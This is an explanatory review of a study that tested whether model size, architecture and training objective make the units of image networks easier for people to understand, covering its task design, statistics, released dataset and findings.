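# Do model size, architecture and training objective change how well people understand the units of image models?

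## What a unit is and how people are tested on it

An image network applies a long series of simple numerical operations to the pixels of a picture to produce an output, such as the label "lizard" or a list of numbers for other software to use. The network contains thousands of small elements called units, and each unit produces a number for every picture, high for some and low for others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks through their inner parts, often start with single units, much as neuroscientists around 1960 recorded from single cells in a cat's visual cortex. The interpretability researchers hope that if people can work out what makes a unit's number high, they can later work out how units combine.

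Networks differ greatly in size, internal design and training. The best-known study of whether these differences make units easier or harder for people to understand is *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). It gave people the same test on nine models and found no practically relevant difference between them. Neither more parameters nor more training data made units easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, a network almost a decade old at the time. How far we can rely on this result depends on what counts as a unit and what the participants do in the test.

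### Units in convolutional networks and in transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter in a layer produces a grid of activations, one for each position, and this grid goes by the name of channel or feature map. If a filter picks up horizontal stripes, its grid has high values wherever the picture contains horizontal stripes. A test on people needs one number per image, so researchers average over the positions. For channel $c$ of a layer with $H \times W$ positions, the activation for image $x$ is

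$$a_c(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} A_{c,h,w}(x)$$

where $A_{c,h,w}(x)$ is the value at position $(h,w)$. The unit is the channel, read through this average. The average does lose something: a channel that fires hard in one corner and a channel that fires weakly everywhere can come out with the same number.

A vision transformer, as designed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), instead cuts the image into small square patches, projects each patch linearly to a list of numbers and adds a learned code for its position. The lists then pass through blocks with two main parts. Self-attention lets each patch take in information from anywhere in the image, even in the lowest layers, and the feed-forward layer then processes each patch on its own. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues define a unit as the $i$-th entry of the list, summed over all patches.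 The number of patches is fixed, so the sum ranks images exactly as an average would. In ViT-B16, the transformer they used most, each patch has a list of 768 numbers, except inside the feed-forward layer, where the list expands to 3,072 and then shrinks back.

How easy a unit is to understand depends on which of these lists it comes from. Ghiasi and colleagues synthesized images for the keys, queries and values, the lists that self-attention uses to decide which patches exchange information. These images showed high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and deep layers. Images for feed-forward units were far clearer. They attribute the difference to the lengths of the lists, since the 768 numbers in a key, query or value have to represent a great many concepts, while the 3,072 feed-forward units allow some separation between them.

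*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a different reason for choosing the same layer. It argues that asking whether a neuron is interpretable makes sense only where the architecture singles out individual neurons, for instance by applying an activation function to each number separately. Neurons in convolutional networks and in transformers' feed-forward layers meet this condition. The running list that passes between a transformer's blocks does not, because one could rotate it and undo the rotation in the next weights, which would change the list's entries but not the model's output. The nine-model study tested its transformers only in the feed-forward layers.

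A unit can be a channel, a single neuron or a learned direction in a layer's activation space. For an image $x$, the activations $f(x)$ of a layer with $N$ neurons form a point in an $N$-dimensional space in which each neuron is an axis. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* that any other direction $u$ in that space also assigns each image a number, $f(x) \cdot u$. A direction can therefore be tested in the same way as a neuron. Researchers look for such directions by clustering, or with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that express a layer's activations using a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

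### Dataset exemplars and feature visualizations

The obvious way to explain a unit to someone is to show them pictures that excite it. Using dataset exemplars for this takes little compute. Researchers run a large collection of photographs through the network, usually the standard labelled set ImageNet, and rank them by how strongly they activate the unit. The photographs at the top of the ranking are the exemplars, and those at the bottom are the ones that excite the unit least.

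A known weakness of exemplars is that different features often appear together in photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit sensitive to feathers. Its exemplars would probably show birds, and a viewer could not easily tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the blue sky.

Feature visualization is meant to avoid this problem. The method, as described in *Feature Visualization* (2017), starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, changes the pixels to raise it, and repeats. Ideally the resulting image contains the feathers and no bird. Without constraints, however, the optimization yields an image full of meaningless fine-grained noise to which the network still responds strongly. Practitioners therefore add constraints, such as penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels,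 or shifting, rotating and rescaling the image at random before each step so that only patterns robust to such changes build up. They may also add a diversity term, which makes several images for the same unit differ from one another in case the unit responds to more than one thing.

Some units respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. When images were generated to activate one GoogLeNet unit, with a diversity term to make them differ from each other, they showed cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Such units are the main reason for doubting that neurons are the right thing to explain.

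### One trial of the two-image choice task

The participant sees two query images, one above the other in the middle of the screen, and has to pick the one that excites the unit more. On the right are nine reference images that excite the unit strongly, and on the left are nine that excite it least. The references are exemplars in some versions and feature visualizations in others, but the query images are always real photographs. One query image comes from the top of the unit's ranking and the other from the bottom, and neither is among the references.

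Participants don't need to know what a unit is. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) told lay participants that the references were the "favorite" and "non-favorite" images of a computer program, and asked which query image would be another favorite. Suppose the unit responds to feathers. The right-hand block might show parrots, a feather boa and a duck, and the left-hand block car parks and plates of food. The query images are a heron and a brick wall. The participant clicks a number from 1 to 3 beside the heron, which records both the choice and their confidence in it, and a green frame appears around the picture. In the nine-model study, the frame was red after a wrong answer. Participants in that study never saw the same unit twice in a session, so the feedback could help them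 learn the task but not a particular unit.

A unit's interpretability score is the percentage of correct choices, and a model's score is the average over the units tested. Random guessing gives 50%, so a unit's score of 50% means its reference images didn't help people choose. Because half of all guesses are right, someone who recognized the answer in 60% of trials and guessed in the other 40% would score 80% on average. A model could score 80% because every unit scores 80%, or because 60% of the units score 100% and the rest score 50%.

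Borowski and colleagues chose query images from the two extremes of the ranking to measure the best performance people could reach. Even a perfect score therefore shows only that people can tell a picture that excites the unit very strongly from one that hardly excites it at all. It does not show that they could name the feature or predict how the unit would react to an ordinary photograph. The experimenters were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not say how they had done it.

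The task was built to check whether feature visualizations deserved their reputation, not to compare models. In a laboratory experiment with ten participants and 45 channels of GoogLeNet, people scored 92 ± 2% with exemplars, which were meant to be the baseline, and 82 ± 4% with feature visualizations (the margins are two standard errors). With no references, they stayed close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 participants, experts did no better than lay people, which made it possible to recruit participants cheaply online.

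Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. They made two copies of a photograph that excites a unit, covered a square patch in a different place on each, and asked 323 crowd workers which copy still excites the unit more. People scored 60% with no references, 67 to 68% with feature visualizations, and 66 to 67% with exemplars or other kinds of reference image. Always picking the copy that leaves the main object visible would have scored 63%. The network was GoogLeNet again, but people shown exemplars scored about 67%, compared with 92% on the earlier task. Scores depend on the task as well as the unit, so scores from different tasks can't be compared directly.

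### The families of models

The comparisons cover a few model families, which overlap because some are defined by architecture and others by training. The convolutional networks range from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a recent design with 89 million. Vision transformers are the patch-based networks described above. In standard training, both kinds of network learn to predict category labels that people gave the images.

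CLIP-style models learn to match pictures with their captions. Ghiasi and colleagues found that this affects the units, some of which respond to abstract ideas in a CLIP-trained transformer. One responds to music across a wide range of scenes, and another to morbidity. Self-supervised models learn from pictures alone, without labels or captions, for example by learning that two altered copies of a photograph belong together. Adversarially trained models learn from images with small perturbations chosen to fool them, so that such perturbations change their output less after training.

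Units in different model families can look rather alike. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people inspected features from every layer of a standard transformer, a CLIP model and the self-supervised DINOv2. The paper reports a general progression from colours and lines in early layers to objects and concepts in late ones, a pattern also familiar from convolutional networks. People can sort the features of all these models into similar categories, but this doesn't show whether they find the units equally easy to predict.

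### Why anyone expected scale to help

One argument starts from behaviour. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, had 90 people sort distorted pictures (sketches, silhouettes, noisy photographs and so on) into 16 categories, and put the same pictures to 52 models. They wanted to know whether people and models fail on the same images. Raw agreement is a poor guide, since two judges who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of images whatever their mistakes are. They therefore used error consistency,

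$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

where $o$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $e$ is the share one would expect from two independent judges of the same accuracy. In many cases consistency with people rose when the training set grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. A substantial gap remained, and most models agreed with one another about which images to get wrong.

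From this, Zimmermann and colleagues conjectured in their nine-model study that models trained on more data may decide more as people do because they rely on features that people also use, and that units carrying such features may be easier to recognize. The second step is weaker because error consistency measures only the network's final choices. A network could make very human choices while spreading each feature over hundreds of units, none of which people could easily interpret.

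The other argument rests on the superposition hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions that are exactly at right angles to one another, but if slight overlaps are allowed, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $d$. The overlaps cause interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images.

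Elhage and colleagues studied a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposed pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the general condition: far fewer features are active at once than there are neurons, and there are far fewer neurons than features. A network like that cannot have a neuron for every feature, so some neurons must be polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one feature.

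A larger network has more neurons, so it could represent more features with a neuron of their own. Its units would then respond to fewer unrelated things, and people would find them easier to predict. Elhage and colleagues used a similar idea in their working definition of a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network reliably represents with a dedicated neuron, though they grant that the definition is slightly circular.

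The weak point is that only the ratio of features to neurons matters, so there need not be any improvement if the larger network also represents more features. The five-feature example gives some reason to expect that it will, because the small network left out the less important features for lack of room, and extra neurons might be used for features like those. A larger network also doesn't necessarily have more neurons in each layer, because it can gain millions of parameters from additional layers alone.

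### Why adversarial training might help

Adversarially trained models may be easier to understand through feature visualization. The fine-grained noise that spoils unrestrained visualizations seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways that people barely notice but that change a network's output. In both cases an optimizer has found a pattern that strongly affects the network but means nothing to a person. Adversarial training removes many of these patterns, so pixel-by-pixel optimization on such a model should more often produce something a person can recognize. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that the features of such models can be visualized directly and that an input can be approximately reconstructed from its representation. This argument does not apply directly to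 exemplars, which are photographs and contain no optimizer noise.

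## The nine-model experiment and the data it released

Zimmermann and colleagues chose nine models so that at least one direct comparison would test each of these expectations. All nine can classify ImageNet photographs, and they range in size from GoogLeNet to ConvNeXt-B. The models differ in width and depth (GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, the wider WideResNet-50 and the deeper DenseNet-201). To compare building blocks, the researchers included the transformer ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network of almost the same size. To test the effect of training data, they compared ordinary versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B with CLIP-style versions trained on 400 million captioned pictures from LAION, a public collection gathered from the web. To test adversarial training, they compared two versions of ResNet-50.

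| Model | Parameters (millions) | Training images | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 6.8 | ImageNet, about 1 million | category labels |
| DenseNet-201 | about 20 | ImageNet, about 1 million | category labels |
| ResNet-50 | about 26 | ImageNet, about 1 million | category labels |
| Robust ResNet-50 | about 26 | ImageNet, about 1 million | category labels, on adversarially perturbed images |
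| CLIP ResNet-50 | about 38 | LAION, 400 million | matching pictures with captions |
| WideResNet-50 | about 69 | ImageNet, about 1 million | category labels |
| ViT-B | about 87 | ImageNet, about 1 million | category labels |
| CLIP ViT-B | about 87 | LAION, 400 million | matching pictures with captions |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | ImageNet, version not stated | category labels |

The researchers give parameter counts only for GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B. The other counts in the table are the usual rounded figures for these architectures, and those for the CLIP-style models cover only the image encoder. ConvNeXt-B has versions trained on ImageNet collections of different sizes, and the researchers do not specify which one they used.

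### Which units people saw

GoogLeNet alone has roughly seven thousand units. The researchers estimated that testing all of them would take more than 200,000 answers and cost around $25,000, so they drew 84 units at random from each model. For each draw, they picked an eligible layer uniformly at random, then picked a unit within it the same way. Convolutional networks have more channels in their later layers, so drawing from the full list of units would have over-represented those layers.

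Because of this scheme, a model's score does not estimate the average over all its units. With $L$ eligible layers, $n_\ell$ units in layer $\ell$, and $s_u$ for the interpretability score of unit $u$, the score estimates

$$S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{n_\ell}\sum_{u \in \ell} s_u$$

so each layer has the same weight however many units it holds. The layers of a ResNet-50 have between 64 and 2,048 channels, and any one channel in the narrowest layer is therefore 32 times as likely to enter the sample as any one channel in the widest. That is a sensible way to describe a network from bottom to top, but someone who wants to know how understandable a typical unit is would have to reweight the scores.

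The eligible layers also differ from model to model. In most of the convolutional networks, they are the convolution layers, the normalization layers and the outputs of blocks with skip connections (shortcuts that add a block's input to its output). The researchers left out the first convolutions, whose filters people can inspect directly. For GoogLeNet, they followed earlier experiments and used only the last layers of each inception block, the module this network repeats. For the two transformers, they used only the feed-forward layers.

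In the ResNets, this pool contains many channels twice, once before and once after batch normalization. After training, batch normalization only multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another. If the multiplier is positive, photographs rank in the same order on both versions, so the two units would give participants the same task. This double counting probably does little harm. The narrower pool for GoogLeNet matters more, because GoogLeNet is the baseline for the claim that newer models are no easier to understand, and the study has no data on whether GoogLeNet's other layers would have scored higher or lower.

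### From ranked photographs to trials

The researchers ran the ImageNet training set through each model once and ranked the photographs for every sampled unit. A single pair of query images might be very easy or very hard, so they prepared 20 trials per unit. The 180 photographs that activated the unit most became candidates for the reference images, and the next 20 became the query images. To keep the reference sets comparable, they divided the 180 candidates into nine groups of 20 and gave each trial one photograph from each group, using none twice. They did the same with the photographs at the bottom of the ranking.

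A query image that "excites the unit strongly" in this experiment ranks between 181st and 200th out of more than a million, and the references always rank a little higher. Participants never judge photographs from the other 99.9% of the dataset.

The researchers used ten of the 20 trials for each unit in the experiment and kept the rest for later work. Three participants answered each trial, which gives 30 answers per unit.

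### Participants and quality checks

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The researchers admitted workers from the United States, Canada, Great Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland who had at least 2,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of at least 99%. Each session paid $2.79, based on a target of $15 an hour, which implies about eleven minutes of work.

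Each session began with at least five practice trials, followed by 40 real trials mixed with five catch trials, which were hand-picked to have fairly obvious answers. The researchers gave no advice on strategy, such as watching for colours or shapes, to avoid steering people towards particular features.

They kept a session only if the worker

- solved the practice trials within three attempts (the main text of the paper puts the limit at two),
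- spent at least 15 seconds on the instructions,
- got at least four of the five catch trials right,
- took between 135 and 2,500 seconds in all,
- and did not choose the same screen position, upper or lower, in more than 90% of trials.

Each of these limits is lenient on its own. Someone clicking at random has a 6/32 chance (about 19%) of getting four or more catch trials right, and a worker can meet the 135-second limit by spending under three seconds on each trial. Even so, 57,310 of the 133,310 recorded answers (43%) failed, including 10,570 that failed only because a technical fault had let the worker take part again. The scores therefore describe experienced workers who were paying attention. The catch trials do not depend on the model under test, so the filter should not favour one model over another.

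Recruitment continued until 63 people had passed for each combination of model and kind of reference image. Each person answered 40 trials on 40 different units, which gave 2,520 answers per combination, or 30 for each of 84 units. Nine models were tested with exemplars and seven with feature visualizations, making 16 combinations and 40,320 answers in total. Nobody could take part twice, so different people judged different models.

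### Settings for the feature visualizations

Exemplars need no tuning, since a ranking produces them. Feature visualization has settings, and practitioners had chosen the customary values for one network, GoogLeNet. The two most important settings are the number of optimization steps and the weight on the diversity term. The researchers found that good values, which the two first authors judged by eye, depended on the model and the unit's place in it, and sometimes differed between two units in the same layer. Fixed values would have favoured some models over others. The settings also interact, because a heavier diversity term slows the optimization, so more steps are needed.

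They therefore let a procedure set both for each unit. To choose the number of steps, it runs at least 2,500, records the gradient's size at each one, and smooths that record over a wide window. It stops when the average size in the latest window is higher than in the window before, meaning the gradient has stopped shrinking.

To choose the diversity weight, the procedure first records the unit's highest activation on any photograph in the dataset. It checks that a visualization made without a diversity term exceeds this activation. Then it looks for the largest weight at which the visualizations still activate the unit at least as strongly as that photograph, trying 1, 10, 100 and so on until one fails. If 100 works and 1,000 fails, six rounds of binary search between them narrow the answer to a range about 14 wide, and the procedure takes the lower end. Participants therefore saw only visualizations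 that activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset.

Generating one batch of images took between 2 and 90 minutes on a graphics card, depending mostly on the width of the layer, and a full model took about 12 hours on 25 cards (24 hours for ConvNeXt-B). The procedure removes an obvious source of unfairness between models by equalizing how strongly the images activate the units. But an image can activate a unit more strongly than any photograph does and still show a person nothing recognizable. The researchers do not claim to have settled whether the procedure also produces the clearest possible images for each network. They revisited only these two settings and left the rest of the method unchanged.

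The experiment included no visualizations for the two vision transformers. The ordinary method gave incoherent images when applied to their feed-forward units. Ghiasi and colleagues had published a version for transformers that produces intelligible images, but one step adds large-scale noise, which Zimmermann and colleagues think amounts to a random search for images that excite the unit. When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible again. They decided not to use a method they could not justify, so every comparison that involves a transformer uses only exemplars.

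### How many units the study needed

The number 84 came from a power analysis, a calculation made before an experiment of how much data it needs to detect an effect of a given size. The researchers first ran a pilot on GoogLeNet and the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The participants were the first authors and other members of the laboratory, and each of them saw both models. The average scores differed by 10 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 15 points. Dividing the one by the other gives Cohen's $d$, the usual measure of effect size:

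$$d = \frac{0.10}{0.15} \approx 0.67$$

They declared a difference of 10 points practically relevant, and they use this threshold when they report "no practically relevant differences" between models. The threshold came from the pilot, and they offer no independent argument that understanding starts to suffer at 10 points rather than at 5 or 15.

They wanted a 95% chance of detecting such a difference, and a 1% chance of a false alarm in a single test, which leaves room for five tests at an overall 5%. If scores were normally distributed, the number of units per model would be roughly

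$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_{0.995} + z_{0.95})^2}{d^2} = \frac{2\,(2.58 + 1.64)^2}{0.67^2} \approx 80$$

where $z_q$ is the point below which a share $q$ of the standard normal distribution lies. Interpretability scores are proportions that mostly fall between 50% and 100%, so they are unlikely to be normal. The researchers planned for the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the scores and needs slightly more data. Their software gave 86 units.

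Each unit's score is estimated from right-or-wrong answers, and the researchers collected 30 answers per unit to keep the score's standard error below 10 points. Earlier experiments had asked each participant for up to 24 trials. Longer sessions yield more answers for the same time spent on instructions, but very long ones tire people until they guess, and the researchers compromised on 40 real trials per participant. At that length, 86 units would have required 64.5 participants, so they used 84 units, which required 63.

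### What the design can resolve

For a single unit, the resolution is coarse. If people's true rate of success on a unit is 80%, the standard error of its measured score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.073$$

or about 7 points, and the measured score will usually land somewhere between 66% and 94%. Two units that come out at 70% and 90% are only two standard errors apart.

The formula also assumes 30 independent answers, but the study collected three answers on each of ten trials. Some pairs of query images are easier than others, so three answers on the same pair give less information about a unit than three answers on different pairs. If the success rates of a unit's trials vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error rises from 7 to about 9 points.

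Averaging over units helps a great deal. With a standard deviation of 15 points between units, as in the pilot, the standard error of a difference between two models is

$$15 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{84}} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

For one pair of models chosen in advance, the 95% interval extends about 4.5 points to either side of the measured difference. A measured gap of 3 points would rule out a true gap of 10, which is the kind of conclusion the design supports best.

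Nine models make 36 pairs, however, and the power analysis had allowed for five tests. The researchers corrected for this with Holm's method, in which the smallest p-value has to fall below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on. Meeting the first threshold takes a difference of about 3.2 standard errors, or 7.4 points. These figures are approximate because the researchers used Conover's test, which compares ranks. A true difference of 10 points would meet that threshold almost nine times in ten, and a true difference of 5 points only about 15% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that two models are equal, and the measured difference and its error bar are more informative than whether the result was significant.

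A 5-point difference is not negligible either. Because half of all guesses are right, it means that people see what the unit responds to in one more trial in ten. For readers who consider that gain worthwhile, the study does not settle the question.

The standard error of 2.3 points also leaves out differences in accuracy between workers. These matter because the main experiment, unlike the pilot, did not show the models to the same people. If workers' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a guess, the average of 63 workers has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the standard error of a difference between two models grows from 2.3 to about 2.9. That does not change the conclusions about gaps of 10 points, but it makes small gaps even harder to interpret.

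### ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability

The researchers published the answers as a dataset, ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI), which they describe as the first with human measurements for several models and more than one method of explanation. It contains the participant's choice, confidence rating and reaction time for each answer, as well as the query images and the reference images (exemplars and visualizations). The experiment cost about 12,000 dollars in worker payments and fees, including the sessions that failed the checks.

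Zimmermann and colleagues released the data in July 2023 on Zenodo, a public research repository. Version 1.0 of the dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), is a 1.7 GB download. Answers that passed all checks are in `responses_main.csv`. The others are in `responses_lower_quality.csv`, which the researchers recommend only for development and debugging. Zenodo labels the dataset "open", which describes access, not licensing terms. The query images are ImageNet photographs with their own terms, so anyone who plans to republish them should check those terms and the dataset's licence.

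The final paper reports 133,310 answers, of which 76,000 passed. The Zenodo description gives "more than" 120,000 and 69,000, so it is worth counting the rows before quoting either pair. Both totals exceed the 40,320 answers behind the comparison of the nine models. The researchers repeated the test with harder query images on two of the ResNets, which accounts for at least part of the surplus. Averaging all the answers for a unit might therefore mix easy trials with hard ones.

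The unit counts are also inconsistent. Nine models with 84 units each make 756, but the paper reports 767. An early version by Zimmermann and colleagues gives 767 in one place and 760 in another, and neither the paper nor the Zenodo page explains the difference. The extra units may come from the experiment with harder trials. By an oversight, only 63 of its 80 units were the same at every level of difficulty, so some units in the data may not be among the original 84. A user can check this by counting how many answers each unit has in each condition.

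IMI records how well people did on each unit, but users have to supply the predictors, such as statistics of the unit's activations. The researchers also left it to users to divide the data into training and test sets, because the right division depends on the purpose. A measure meant for new networks has to be tested on whole models left out of training, while for a measure meant for one network, holding out units is enough. Holding out single answers would be a mistake in either case, because most of what makes a unit easy or hard is the same for all 30 of its answers.

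Noise in the labels limits how well any predictor can match them. Suppose the measured scores of units have a standard deviation of 15 points, and having only 30 answers per unit adds noise with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Then about a quarter of the variance is noise, and even a perfect predictor of the true scores would correlate with the measured scores at only about 0.87. Uneven trials lower this limit further.

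The researchers tested two explanations of their own for why people find some units easier to understand. The first was that a unit is easier when it fires at one clear spot in the image, which they measured by the local contrast in the grid of activations. The rank correlations between this measure and the interpretability score ranged from −0.24 to 0.14 across the seven convolutional networks, which does not support the idea. The second was that units that fire rarely are easier because they respond to something specific. The researchers measured the share of ImageNet validation images in which a unit did not fire anywhere, and again found no strong relationship.

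The second result looks a little stronger than the paper suggests. The correlation was positive in eight of the nine models. It was 0.40 in the CLIP ResNet-50, 0.34 in DenseNet-201 and 0.29 in the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and 0.19 or less in the other six. Rare firing is a poor predictor, but it probably isn't irrelevant.

For almost all the models, participants who saw exemplars were right more often when they felt confident. With feature visualizations, this held for at most two models, so participants had little sense of when they had understood the unit. Weighting answers by confidence would therefore help with the exemplar data but add noise to the feature visualization data.

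So far, IMI has mainly been used as its makers intended, to calibrate automatic substitutes for human participants. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel built one such substitute, the Machine Interpretability Score, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The companion page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, plots this score against the human score of every unit in IMI.

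## What the nine-model experiment found for size, architecture, training data and robustness

With exemplars as references, participants chose the right query image in about 80% of trials for each of the nine models. Zimmermann and colleagues plot the averages without giving exact values, but readers can compute them from the accepted answers in *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability*.

The researchers compared each pair of models with Conover's test, which ranks the units of all the models together by score and then compares the two models' average ranks. After Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, only a few of the 36 pairs differ significantly. No model beats GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of the nine. ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, the two most recent designs, score below it.

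Participants scored 92% on GoogLeNet in the earlier laboratory experiment by Borowski and colleagues, so overall scores depend on the procedure as well as the network.

### Size, width and depth

Scores for how well people understand units do not rise with model size, although the largest model, ConvNeXt-B, has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, GoogLeNet. These two models also differ in age, design and training recipe, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size.

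Comparing ResNet-50 with WideResNet-50 comes closer to a controlled test. They have the same number of layers and were trained on the same labelled photographs, but WideResNet-50 has more channels. If units are hard to understand because there are too few for each feature to have its own, the extra channels should help. The experiment found no practically relevant difference in how well people understood the two models' units.

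Comparing WideResNet-50 with ResNet-50 is a weaker test of the superposition argument than it looks. The standard WideResNet-50 doubles the channels only in the inner layers of each block, and the layers that pass results between blocks are as wide as in ResNet-50. In a typical block, four of the seven eligible layers are wider (the first two convolutions and their normalization layers), so roughly three in seven of the sampled units come from layers with no extra channels.

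DenseNet-201 helps separate the effect of depth from that of size, because it has four times as many layers as ResNet-50 but fewer parameters. Its units were also no easier to understand.

All nine models have fewer than 100 million parameters. The largest vision model at the time was a transformer with 22 billion, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, and its developers had not released the weights. Given the trends they saw, the researchers think it unlikely that testing more models would change the findings much. That is a reasonable guess, since nothing in the data suggests that scores would rise in larger models, but it extrapolates from a 13-fold range of sizes to models hundreds of times larger.

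### Convolutional networks and transformers

ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B have almost the same number of parameters, and both were trained on category labels. The transformer's units were no easier to understand than the convolutional network's, and both models' units were harder to understand than GoogLeNet's.

The experiment favoured the transformer in one respect, because the researchers tested only its feed-forward layers, which Ghiasi and colleagues had found to give much clearer images than the keys, queries and values. For most of the convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt-B, they took units from convolutions, normalization layers and block outputs alike. GoogLeNet was the exception, with units from only the last layers of each inception block. Since the transformer still did no better, the experiment gives little reason to think that transformer units in general are easier to understand.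 A sample from all of the transformer's layers might have scored lower, but the researchers did not test this.

### Labels and captions

The CLIP-style models learned from about 400 times as many images as their ImageNet counterparts, but the researchers found no practically relevant gain in interpretability with either ResNet-50 or ViT-B. Because the result held for both architectures, it is less likely to be a quirk of one.

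The CLIP-style models also had a different training objective. If more data made units clearer and the new objective made them less clear, the two effects could cancel out in the average. The averages could also hide changes inside the networks, and the way scores vary from early to late layers, discussed below, is some evidence of such a change.

### Adversarial training and feature visualizations

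Adversarial training made the clearest difference in the experiment, but only when people saw feature visualizations. The researchers tested seven models this way, leaving out the two transformers. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than the standard ResNet-50, and higher than every other model except GoogLeNet.

If scores vary between units as much as they did in the pilot, a difference has to be about 7 points to pass Holm's correction for the 21 pairs among seven models, so the advantage over each of the five beaten models was probably at least that large. GoogLeNet and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 differed by 10 points on average in the pilot, but the main experiment found no significant difference between them with feature visualizations. Small pilots often give unreliable estimates of the size of a difference.

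The result fits the argument that adversarial training removes many of the meaningless patterns that spoil feature visualizations. If the units themselves had become clearer, scores with exemplars should also have risen, but the researchers report no such gain. The most likely explanation is that adversarial training improved the synthesized images but left the units about as hard to understand as before.

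Even for this model, exemplars helped people far more than feature visualizations did. The same was true of the other six, which extends to several architectures a result that Borowski and colleagues had shown only for GoogLeNet. People also gave higher confidence ratings with exemplars for every model. The experiment therefore gives anyone with a large collection of photographs to rank no reason to prefer an adversarially trained model. The gain matters for someone who has the network but no suitable photographs and so has to rely on visualizations.

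Which units are easy to understand also depends on the kind of reference image. Across the units within each model, Spearman's rank correlation between scores with exemplars and scores with visualizations was 0.46 for WideResNet-50 and 0.37 for GoogLeNet, but only 0.11 for both ResNet-50 and its CLIP-style version.

Noise explains part of this. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* estimates that even a perfect predictor would correlate with the human scores at only about 0.82, because each score comes from only about 30 answers. If both sets of scores are that noisy, two methods that agreed perfectly about every unit would show a correlation of about

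$$0.82 \times 0.82 \approx 0.67$$

The value for WideResNet-50 is not very far below this limit, but a correlation of 0.11 is much too low for noise to explain.

An interpretability score therefore describes a unit together with a way of explaining it. Zimmermann and colleagues consider the objection that the models might already be interpretable, and that researchers haven't found the best explanation method. They reply that they used the two best and most widely used methods and that neither showed any benefit from scale, but they accept that other methods might lead to other conclusions. This possibility is hard to dismiss because the adversarially trained ResNet-50's advantage over the standard version depends on which of the two methods people use.

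### Accuracy and human-like decisions

The nine models correctly classify roughly 60% to 85% of ImageNet validation photographs. Scores with feature visualizations fall as this accuracy rises, while scores with exemplars show no dependence on it.

The decline is based on seven models, and the researchers describe it from a plot without giving a correlation coefficient. With seven models, a rank correlation needs an absolute value of at least about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level.

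Two of the seven models could account for much of the decline for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, and it improves feature visualizations by making them easier to optimize. GoogLeNet is one of the weaker classifiers in the set, and practitioners had developed feature visualization largely on it. The researchers retuned only two of the method's settings for the other models.

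The lack of any dependence with exemplars is also weak evidence. If accuracy and interpretability had a correlation of −0.5 across all vision models, a sample of nine would show a significant correlation only about one time in four. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* did find a correlation of about −0.5 between accuracy and automatic interpretability scores across 835 models. If people's scores followed the same pattern, an experiment with nine models would still often find no significant correlation.

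The researchers also tested the conjecture that had motivated the study, that people recognize units more easily in models whose decisions resemble people's. They measured this resemblance by each model's average rank on the benchmark by Geirhos and colleagues, which combines how closely a model's accuracy on distorted pictures matches people's with how often the model and people get the same pictures right or wrong. More human-like models did not have units that were easier to understand, which was similar to the result for accuracy.

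This counts against the conjecture, though with nine models it can only rule out a strong relationship.

### Differences between the units of one model

Units differ far more than models do. In the pilot, the standard deviation of scores between units was 15 points. Suppose the nine averages were spread evenly over a range of 10 points, which is as wide as they could be without a practically relevant difference. Their standard deviation would be about 3.2 points, and the share of the total variance in unit scores that comes from the choice of model would be

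$$\frac{3.2^2}{3.2^2 + 15^2} \approx 0.04$$

About 4% of the variance would depend on which model a unit belongs to, and the other 96% would come from differences between units of the same model and from noise. Someone who wants units that people can understand will gain more by choosing carefully among one network's units than by switching to a different network.

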